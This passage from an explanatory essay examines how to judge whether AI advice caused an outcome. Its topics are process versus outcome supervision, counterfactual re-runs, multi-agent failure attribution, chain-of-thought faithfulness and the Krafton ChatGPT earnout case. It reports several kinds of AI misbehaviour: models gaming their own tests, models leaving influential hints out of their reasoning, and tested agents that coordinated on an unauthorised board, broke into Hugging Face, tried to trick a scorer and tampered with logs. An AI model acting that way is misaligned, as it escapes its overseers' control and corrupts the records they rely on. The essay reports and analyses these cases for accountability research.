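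This worked because researchers could simulate the game. They knew the probability of every card and the program's exact strategy, and they could estimate the value of a position by having programs play each other. The method required accurate card probabilities, but it still worked if the value estimates were inaccurate.

An economist could try the same thing with the drought. Suppose a drought reduces the country's growth by 3 percentage points and has a 10% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is 0.3 points. The economist would add 2.7 points to the growth that followed the minister's decision if there was a drought, and subtract 0.3 if there wasn't. But if the true chance of drought is 20%, these corrections no longer cancel out, and they make every adviser look better by an average of 0.3 points a year. More data would not remove the error. The economist would have to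 make the same kind of guess for oil prices, foreign elections and everything else that might affect growth.

The best-known example of judging a single move comes from Go, a board game with no dice or cards. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to expert commentators. Google later wrote that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

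The win was poor evidence for the move, because AlphaGo won most of the games and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Being unusual didn't make the move good either. A beginner can make a move that no expert would consider, and Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, was just as improbable by Google's estimate. Better evidence is available because the game, unlike the devaluation, can be replayed. Anyone with a strong program can return to the position before move 37, try other moves, and play the game out thousands of times under the same rules, with a clear winner each time.

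### Judging the reasoning

If a result is weak evidence of how good the advice was, and nobody can calculate how much of the result was luck, we can examine the reasoning behind the advice. Developers face a similar choice when they train an AI system. They can reward it for good results (outcome-based supervision) or for good reasoning steps (process-based supervision).

In a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the process. In one of their examples, a developer trains an AI system to advise a business. The developer could train it on the profits that followed past decisions, so that it learns to recommend what looks good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to recommend what looks good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools to help evaluate the options. The system could also combine the two approaches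 by using predicted profits to choose between options that the supervisor finds equally good.

The essay gives two main reasons to prefer good process. The first is that for policy decisions and long-range forecasts, data on results is expensive or impossible to collect. People trust some things without such data. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The second is that a system rewarded for results may learn to make the results look good. An adviser rewarded for the growth rate might recommend changing how the country measures growth.

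Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a system can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises an earlier finding that rewarding only the final answer was enough to make most answers right, but did not make the reasoning sound. Sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, although some of it could come from a model trained to predict whether answers were right.

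*The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls checking every step the gold standard, but notes that each check needs a human expert or a formal proof-checker. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, finds that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, while human labels for each step cost too much. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to get feedback on individual steps without people.

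Judging a step is also harder outside mathematics, because there may be no single right one. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) makes this point about long pieces of writing, and proposes judging each section on its quality instead of marking it right or wrong. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) judges management advice similarly, using criteria that include whether the advice respects the manager's constraints, whether someone could act on it, and how well the system justifies it. A persuasive but mistaken recommendation could score well on all three.

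### What if nobody can follow the reasoning?

AlphaGo's Move 37 illustrates the obvious objection to judging a decision by its process. A panel of Go experts asked to approve the move beforehand would probably have refused. If AI systems become as good at analyzing economies as AlphaGo was at playing Go, human judges may likewise reject their best advice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept this drawback. In their training method, an overseer rewards each step for how useful it seems likely to be, never for what it leads to. In one experiment, a system wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad programs could pass. With MONA, the system scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not seen. MONA did not encourage easy tests, because the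 system was not rewarded for making its next step easier.

The researchers say that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA because the move's value surprised people. But they point out that rewarding it was safe because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the measure of success may be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be brilliant, or it could be bad and still score well. They propose MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for those of early 2025.

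The minister loses less by ignoring the result than they would in Go, because one result provides so little evidence. The ministry might miss a brilliant policy that no economist could understand, but it could not have reliably told that policy from a mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest dividing the work into the largest steps that an overseer can judge accurately. An economist who can't assess the whole recommendation may still be able to check the reserves figure, the export estimate and the inflation forecast. The system can explain each step before the overseer approves it, though the researchers warn that this gives the system more opportunity to win approval for a bad step. The explanation also helps only if the stated reasons are the real ones.

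The overseer can spend much more effort on approval than anyone could during normal use, for example by setting up a prediction market or commissioning a research project. A ministry could do the same for a devaluation if it had a few weeks, but not during a run on the currency. Other AI systems can help look for errors, which is part of what Ought proposed, but then someone has to decide how much to trust those systems.

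None of this requires perfect foresight. In another MONA experiment, a system pushed boxes into a hole in a simple simulated world, and the method still worked when the overseer's estimates were somewhat inaccurate. When the estimates were very inaccurate, the system had to take some account of later rewards to do the task well. This is encouraging, but an economy is much harder to judge than this simulated world.

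Checking steps can also miss what the system left out. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether work had succeeded, then measured how well they could find the first mistake. The training helped less with AI agents' work than with mathematics, where judging the answer usually means checking each step. An agent often fails because it didn't take a necessary action or gather enough evidence, so there may be no visibly wrong step.

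If an AI system advises a minister to devalue the currency without ever considering a foreign loan, every step of its argument may be correct, and an economist who checks only those steps will approve it. The economist would be more likely to notice the missing loan if they listed the minister's options before reading the recommendation.

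## What evidence does an AI recommendation leave that human advice does not?

If the ministry saved what it gave an AI system that recommended a devaluation, an investigator can put the same question to the same model many times and change one thing in the input, such as removing a document. A human adviser can't forget the case and consider it again without that document. The adviser can explain afterwards why they recommended a devaluation, but the explanation depends on memory and may be self-serving.

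### Asking again with one fact changed

In a hypothetical inquiry, the minister's question went to the system with several documents, including a central bank report warning that foreign reserves would run out by June. The investigator submits the same material 100 times, and the system recommends devaluing in 92 of the runs. The investigator then removes the report and submits the rest another 100 times, and the system recommends devaluing in only 31.

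Each version needs many runs because a language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. With 100 runs of each, the 61-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so luck can't explain it.

The re-runs show that the system recommended devaluing largely because of the report. They don't show whether the devaluation worked, or even whether the report was accurate. If the central bank had invented the report's figures, the results would still have been 92 and 31.

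Tian and Pearl's limits on the probability of necessity apply here too. The chance that the original recommendation depended on the report is at least (92 − 31) ÷ 92, or 66%, and at most 69 ÷ 92, or 75%. This range is much narrower than the 50% to 100% for whether the recovery depended on the devaluation.

The earlier calculation gave the recovery a 30% chance of depending on the advice. If a recommendation to keep the fixed rate would have affected the minister no more than silence, the chance that the recovery depended on the report is about 20% to 23%. The re-runs replaced one guess with a measurement, but the 30% is still a guess.

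Re-runs can also reveal overdetermination. Suppose a memo from the ministry's economists repeats the warning about reserves. Removing either document alone might leave the number of recommendations near 92, while removing both cuts it to 31. An investigator who tried only one document at a time would wrongly conclude that the warning didn't matter. But the number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten documents give 1,023 combinations to remove, which would take more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs each.

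Deleting a report also shortens the input, which could itself affect the answer. To control for this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, suggest substituting harmless material of the same length. They also suggest keeping the words but changing who appears to have said them, and cite an experiment in which relabelling the source of a wrong claim changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The minister's investigator could attribute the central bank's warning to an opposition party and see whether the system still acts on it.

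### What the ministry has to save

A fair re-run needs all of the original input, including the minister's question and documents, any standing instructions from the developer or the ministry, the earlier conversation, and every web page the system looked up. It also needs the same version of the model. Developers update and retire models, and re-running the question on a newer version shows only what that version would recommend.

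The investigator also needs the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how the system chooses among possible words. At a low temperature the system nearly always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often. The same model might recommend devaluing in 99 of 100 runs at one temperature and in 80 at another.

Re-runs are harder with AI agents, which work in many steps and use tools such as search engines and databases. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changes in outside services limit what a comparison can show. If an agent emailed a bank for a figure, sending the email again might produce a different reply.

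Even a saved copy of everything visible may not be enough to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and restarted it from those copies. A fixed program chose the actions, with no language model involved, and the tools sometimes failed at random. The restarted copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5% and at 20 points when it was 20%, although the copies always agreed with one another.

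The copies had left out how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position as well, every restarted copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare unaltered re-runs with the original record, because re-runs can match each other and still differ from the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so anyone who compared only the grades would have missed the problem.

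Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that an exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers. The investigator can then check only whether the original answer was typical. If 92 of 100 unaltered re-runs recommend devaluing, it probably was. If only three do, either the minister received an unusual answer or the saved input is incomplete.

### What would this answer have been?

The re-runs show what the system tends to recommend without the report. A stricter question is what this particular answer would have been without the report if the random draws used to choose its words had stayed the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to answer it.

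A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then chooses among them at random, favouring the higher scores. One way to do this is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest (score + random number)

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it, and all the randomness in the answer comes from these numbers. To find the counterfactual answer, we change the input, let the model calculate new scores, and add the old random numbers to them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the numbers from the original run. For cases where nobody saved them, Ravfogel and colleagues draw random numbers that would have produced the text the model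 wrote.

Suppose the system's recommendation comes down to one choice between the tokens "devalue" and "hold". Removing the report lowers the score for "devalue" relative to "hold". With the same random numbers, any run that produces "devalue" without the report would also produce it with the report. The 31 runs in 100 that produce "devalue" without the report are therefore all among the 92 that produce it with the report. The other 61 of those 92 depend on the report, so the chance that the original recommendation depended on it is 66%, the bottom of the range.

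But that result depends on how the software uses its random numbers. Another method could produce "devalue" just as often as this one, both with and without the report, and still give a different counterfactual answer, so re-running the software can't show which method it uses. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly on the grounds that researchers have long used the same model to study how people choose. If the ministry's software adds Gumbel noise and saves it, the 66% follows from how the program works. Otherwise the 66% is an assumption, and the evidence supports only a range of 66% to 75%.

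A real recommendation contains hundreds of tokens, and changing an early one alters the scores for all the later ones. Researchers have also mostly used the method for other purposes. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study edits to small models, and found that edits meant to change one thing, such as how a model handles gender, also changed unrelated text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely a rewritten student essay resembles the original.

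### Causes inside a network

For smaller systems, researchers can go further and calculate every cause of an output. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to neural networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. In the paper's example, a bank's network rates a loan applicant as high risk, and the algorithm looks for the smallest sets of facts about the applicant that caused the rating.

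The facts affect one another, so the algorithm needs a causal model of the applicant as well as the network. High expenses without a high income, for example, lead to a negative cash flow. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring such connections more than doubled the typical number of causes reported, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. The minister's investigator faces the same problem, because falling exports and idle export factories are connected, and deleting only the figure for falling exports would leave a set of figures that could hardly occur together.

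The algorithm handled models with up to 28 variables within three minutes each, and 68.7% of its test cases had more than one minimal cause. This is a much simpler task than tracing a recommendation through a large language model, and Strobel and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the correct causal model. Still, their result suggests that a recommendation may have several reasons behind it.

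### Which agent made the mistake?

Some AI systems divide the work among several agents. One might search for data, another do the calculations and a third write the recommendation. If the result is wrong, the ministry will want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They usually define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which is a version of the but-for test.

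The standard benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original evaluation, the best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in only 14.2%.

Results have since improved a lot. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace how possible mistakes spread. They report 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0%. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, do slightly better on the step in runs from automatically generated systems, but much worse in runs from hand-built ones. Runs from the hand-built systems average about 52 steps, compared with about 9 for the others.

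Longer runs are even harder. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) also tested 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, and their best result for identifying the exact step was 23.6%.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best method tested by the benchmark's creators | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
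| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Long runs (156 steps on average) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

These methods look more accurate than they are when judged only on whether they name the responsible agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one older model, GPT-4o, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built systems' runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a simple program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task matched GPT-4o at identifying the step in those runs and beat it at identifying the agent. *ReCast* (2026) identifies the right step in 33.3% of the same kind of run, so newer methods are better but still pick the wrong step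 most of the time.

The answers themselves are also a problem, because experts can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. This produced 12,326 failed runs where the location of the error is known. On 300 of them, Deng and colleagues identified the step 80.3% of the time. Part of the improvement may be because inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

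Most of these methods use only the record of a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader can't tell from the record whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it, and they want researchers to change the suspected step and continue the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does something similar by regenerating one step and measuring how the results change.

However, a successful repair doesn't always identify the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by replacing the suspected action and letting the same agent continue, but acknowledges that an action whose replacement fixes the outcome may not be the earliest cause. For example, if one agent misreads the reserves table at step 3 and another, checking the figures, misses the error at step 9, fixing either step would correct the recommendation.

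### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reveals what actually led to the answer, it gives investigators a record that human advisers rarely leave. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

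Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages may be out of date.

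A recommendation to devalue probably takes a good deal of reasoning, so the main steps are likely to appear in the text, but a small influence, such as the wording of the question, might not. If the minister's question showed a clear preference for devaluing, the system could have followed that preference and written only about exports. The investigator can check by rewording the question so that the minister seems to oppose devaluing. If the number of recommendations to devalue falls from 92 to 40, the minister's apparent preference mattered, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

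#### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

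About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

METR inferred from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. METR says this seemed to be the motive, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Messages that agents wrote to coordinate an attack are better evidence than explanations they might give afterwards, because other agents acted on the messages at the time. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that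 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Investigators can't answer the second question directly from messages, which record only what happened. They would have to recreate the situation and change it.

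### How far did the advice move the minister?

To find out whether the recommendation changed the decision, the most useful record is what the minister thought before seeing it. Psychologists use such records to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the minister first puts the chance that a devaluation would restore growth at 30%. The AI system puts it at 80%, and the minister then settles on 65%. The minister moved 35 of a possible 50 points, so the weight of advice is 0.7. A weight of 0 would mean the minister ignored the advice, and 1 would mean the minister adopted it completely.

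A large weight doesn't mean that the advice changed the decision. In this table, the minister devalues if the final estimate is above 50%.

| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Did the decision change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 80% | 65% | 0.7 | Yes |
| 30% | 80% | 45% | 0.3 | No |
| 55% | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | No |

In the last row, the minister accepted the advice completely but would have devalued without it. An investigator therefore needs to know the minister's first estimate and threshold for acting, as well as the weight the minister gave the advice.

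In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people estimate someone's weight from a photograph, see a second estimate and then revise their own. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the second estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people, although the estimate was the same.

A more recent experiment is closer to the minister's situation. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 executives to predict the price of Nvidia's shares a month later. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone predicted again. Those who used ChatGPT raised their predictions by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group's predictions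 also became less accurate. Because the executives had recorded a first prediction, the researchers could measure how much each person's prediction changed.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people forecasting questions and let some of them consult a language model. Those people forecast more accurately than a comparison group, even when the researchers had set up the model to be overconfident. Flawed advice can therefore improve people's forecasts, which is another reason to measure the influence of advice separately from its quality.

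Unlike the people in these experiments, a single minister has no comparison group. If bad export figures arrive between the two estimates, the weight of advice will include their effect. The ministry can reduce this problem by recording the second estimate as soon as the minister has read the advice. Writing down a first estimate may also make the minister more reluctant to change it, which would reduce the advice's influence.

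A ministry could do all of this with a human adviser too, by recording the minister's estimates before and after a meeting. But an AI system's log can show exactly what advice the system gave the minister and when, while officials may disagree about what a human adviser said in a meeting. The log doesn't show what the minister would have done without that advice if another adviser had stayed silent but was ready to step in.

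### Nobody can re-run the economy

An investigator can rerun a model on the same input, but cannot rerun what happened in a country after a decision. Some AI systems, however, act in simulations that researchers can restart. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a self-driving car that crashes on a simulated track full of obstacles. They rerun the simulation without some of the obstacles to look for a minimal set that is enough to reproduce the crash. This works because the simulator contains everything that affects the car, and they assume that only the track and its obstacles vary.

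An economic simulation has to leave out most of the economy, and its result depends on the economist's assumptions. Suppose a model in which exporters respond strongly to a cheaper currency gives an 80% chance that the recovery needed the devaluation, while a model in which falling interest rates caused most of the recovery gives 30%. Multiplying each figure, as before, by the 60% chance that the advice changed the minister's decision gives a 48% chance that the recovery depended on the advice under the first model, and 18% under the second. Running either model a million times would make its estimate more precise, but would not show which model is right.

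Researchers have also used language models to simulate leaders in political and military crises. This lets them simulate a finance minister or a general without writing equations for how that person behaves. But if a model's training data includes how a real crisis ended, that information will affect its responses, just as the outcome of the Gurkha war affected the judgments of Fischhoff's participants, who could not ignore it. Changing the names may not help much, since details such as the murder of an archduke still make the crisis easy to recognise.

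One way to test such simulations is to compare them with people in the same invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams, but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. A judgment about one decision depends on those particular actions. Even a perfect match would only show that the models behave like experts who know they are playing a game and that nobody will die.

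In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises between nuclear powers. Either the games left out something that restrains real leaders, or the models are poor substitutes for them. If an investigator used the same models to replay a real crisis with one decision changed, the result could be wrong for the same reason, and there would be no real outcome to compare it with.

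## Did ChatGPT's plan cause Krafton's defeat in court?

In June 2025, Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio that Krafton had bought. ChatGPT gave him a plan, Krafton followed most of it, and nine months later a Delaware court ruled against the company. Some lawyers connect these events directly, as in the title *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

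### A contract Kim regretted

The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, set out the facts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* after a three-day trial (Will, 2026). In October 2021, Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio sold enough games. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, so the earnout would reach its maximum at about $150 million of revenue.

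A buyer in this position can save money by delaying a game until the earnout period ends. The contract therefore left control of the studio, including its launches, with its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill. They kept control as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for a cause listed in the contract, such as intentional dishonesty.

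By May 2025, the studio was planning to release an early version of Subnautica 2 on 14 August. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful launch would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Kim already thought Krafton had overpaid for the studio, and he feared looking like a "pushover". On 20 May, he asked Cleveland whether they needed to rush the release. A week later, some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people wanted excuses not to pay.

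By the end of May, Kim had involved Krafton's legal department, and he began to consider dismissing the three managers. On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that if the company dismissed them for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. The opinion quotes no similar warning from the legal department.

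### What survives of the chats

Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He later deleted that conversation. The court knew about the answer because he had complained about it to Park on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and lawyers questioned him about it at trial. In the same Slack exchange, he objected that the studio could set the release date without Krafton. Park sent him the clause that gave the three managers control.

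At ChatGPT's suggestion, according to Will, Kim formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the two sides could not agree. The court could read ChatGPT's reply, a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", because Kim had shared it with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Its summary recommended that Krafton:

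- present the dispute as one about quality and the trust of fans;
- lock down the rights to publish the game on consoles and on Steam, the studio's largest online store for PC games, as well as access to the code;
- prepare materials for a legal defence and seek outside advice;
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and prepare to replace any who left;
- combine legal and financial pressure with softer incentives, so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

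Krafton at first denied that Kim had consulted ChatGPT about the dispute, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*. At trial, Kim said he had used it "like Google Search" and admitted deleting relevant chats. According to Particle News' *Krafton CEO admits ChatGPT use as Subnautica 2 trial wraps in Delaware*, an aggregator's summary, he deleted them because he worried that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, could use Krafton's information.

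### The dismissals

On 10 June, Krafton sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to leading the game's development. Two days later, it posted a message on the studio's websites falsely saying that Cleveland and McGuire were considering an invitation to do so. It also took control of the studio's Steam account, so the studio could not release the game.

Gill then began negotiating a smaller earnout and the three managers' departure. The talks stalled, and on 27 June Yoon told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July, Krafton sent all three managers dismissal letters. The only reason the letters gave was that the managers planned to release the game too early. Fortis Advisors, representing the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later.

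### What the court decided

Will ruled on 16 March 2026. She had to decide whether Krafton had broken the contract, which depended on whether it had valid cause for the dismissals and whether it had any other right to take control.

By the trial, Krafton had stopped relying on the early release as its reason. It argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they were working, and that all three managers had dishonestly downloaded company files. Cleveland was working only about four hours a week, mostly on a film version of Subnautica. But Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. She called the downloads wrong, but found that the three were trying to protect the studio's work and had returned the files. Neither the reduced roles nor the downloads were intentional dishonesty, so Krafton had broken the contract.

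The court put Gill back in charge and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, to 15 September 2026. It did not restore the founders to their part-time roles. It left two questions for a second phase of the case: whether Krafton had acted mainly to deprive the sellers of the earnout, and whether Krafton owed them damages.

The judge did not have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed to any of this. In her account of the facts, she found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations." That finding shows that Krafton's actions mostly matched the plan, but it does not establish what Krafton would have done without it.

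Will also did not mention executives handing their judgment to a machine. Her opinion does not contain the statement, attributed to her by Gioino (2026) in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, that executives are expected to use independent human judgment. The opinion describes Kim involving his legal team before he turned to ChatGPT and asking Park to contact the team again afterwards, although Gioino wrote that he bypassed it.

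Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its options, according to Wccftech's *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO, Restore Steam Access*. It noted that the court had not yet decided on damages or the earnout. In a statement Gamepressure published during the trial, Krafton said the former managers wanted to be restored to jobs they were not doing. This was accurate about the founders, who were not doing their old game development jobs, and Will did not return them to those jobs. It was not true of Gill, who had been running the studio.

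The game came out in early access on 14 May 2026 and sold about 4 million copies within weeks, reportedly enough to trigger the earnout (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Korea Times' *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026) reports that Krafton announced a settlement on 1 July, with both sides agreeing to withdraw all their lawsuits as of 30 June. Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to the Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). Gill told Bloomberg that the team would receive "significantly more" than the original agreement promised and that the bonus would go to everyone at the studio, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win*. He also left the company. Because of the settlement, the court never ruled on whether Krafton's main purpose had been to avoid the earnout.

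### Did the plan change what Krafton did?

The first link, what led ChatGPT to recommend the plan, is almost impossible to test. The opinion quotes the plan but not the question that produced it, and leaves unclear whether Kim gave ChatGPT the contract, so nobody can re-run the request with one fact changed. ChatGPT may have gone from "difficult to cancel" to a plan for a fight simply because Kim's question had changed from whether Krafton could cancel the earnout to what to do if talks failed.

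There is more evidence on the second link, whether the plan changed Krafton's decisions. Will describes three recommendations that Krafton carried out, but there are signs that the company was already leaning toward each of them.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did | Signs that Krafton might have done it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust | Posted the message to fans on 12 June | Executives had said on 27 May that the game wasn't ready, and Yoon circulated a draft announcement on 4 June |
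| Lock down publishing rights | Took control of the Steam account | Kim had complained on 2 June that the studio controlled publishing |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the legal letter and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work | Kim had involved the legal department by the end of May |

These signs are weaker for the Steam account than for the other two. The opinion shows resentment of the studio's control over publishing, but it doesn't show anyone at Krafton proposing to take that control away before ChatGPT did. The message to fans is also directly connected to ChatGPT, because Kim suggested having ChatGPT write it. But Will doesn't give an exact date for the plan, so Yoon's draft could have come before it.

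The dismissals are not in the table because the summary Will quotes doesn't recommend them. A photo caption in Gioino's article says ChatGPT told Krafton to oust Gill. It may have done so in a part of the plan that Will doesn't quote, or in a chat that Kim deleted. But Park's warning was about dismissals, so Kim was already thinking about them before he consulted ChatGPT.

The best argument that ChatGPT influenced the dismissals is that Kim went ahead with them after both Park and ChatGPT had told him how hard it would be to escape the earnout. Something must have made him more willing to take the risk, and the plan may have persuaded him that Krafton could win a fight. However, the talks with Gill also broke down that month, and Yoon suggested a takeover just after they stalled. Kim had a large payment to avoid and no deal in sight, so he might well have dismissed the managers without ChatGPT's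 help.

Kim's deleted questions would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If he asked how to lock the studio out of Steam, ChatGPT was only developing his own idea, and the match between its plan and what Krafton did is very weak evidence of its influence. If he asked only what to do when talks failed, the idea probably came from ChatGPT. The next best evidence would be a list of options that Krafton's staff had drawn up before 2 June. Suppose the chance of finding a list that included the Steam lockout is 40% if Krafton would have locked the studio out without ChatGPT, and 5% if it would not have. The likelihood ratio is 8, so finding such a list would raise the probability that the lockout did not depend on ChatGPT from 50% to 89%. Yoon could also have testified about when he first heard anyone suggest the lockout.

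The surviving evidence may make ChatGPT's influence look greater than it was. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, warns that an executive's own use of AI may not have the same protection. The court saw ChatGPT's plan, but if Krafton's lawyers recommended the same steps, it might never have seen their memos. However, the chats that Kim deleted might have shown that ChatGPT had more influence than the surviving plan suggests.

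On this evidence, ChatGPT probably affected how Krafton ran its campaign against the studio, and may have been the source of the Steam lockout. The dismissals are much less likely to have depended on ChatGPT.

### Would Krafton have lost without the chatbot?

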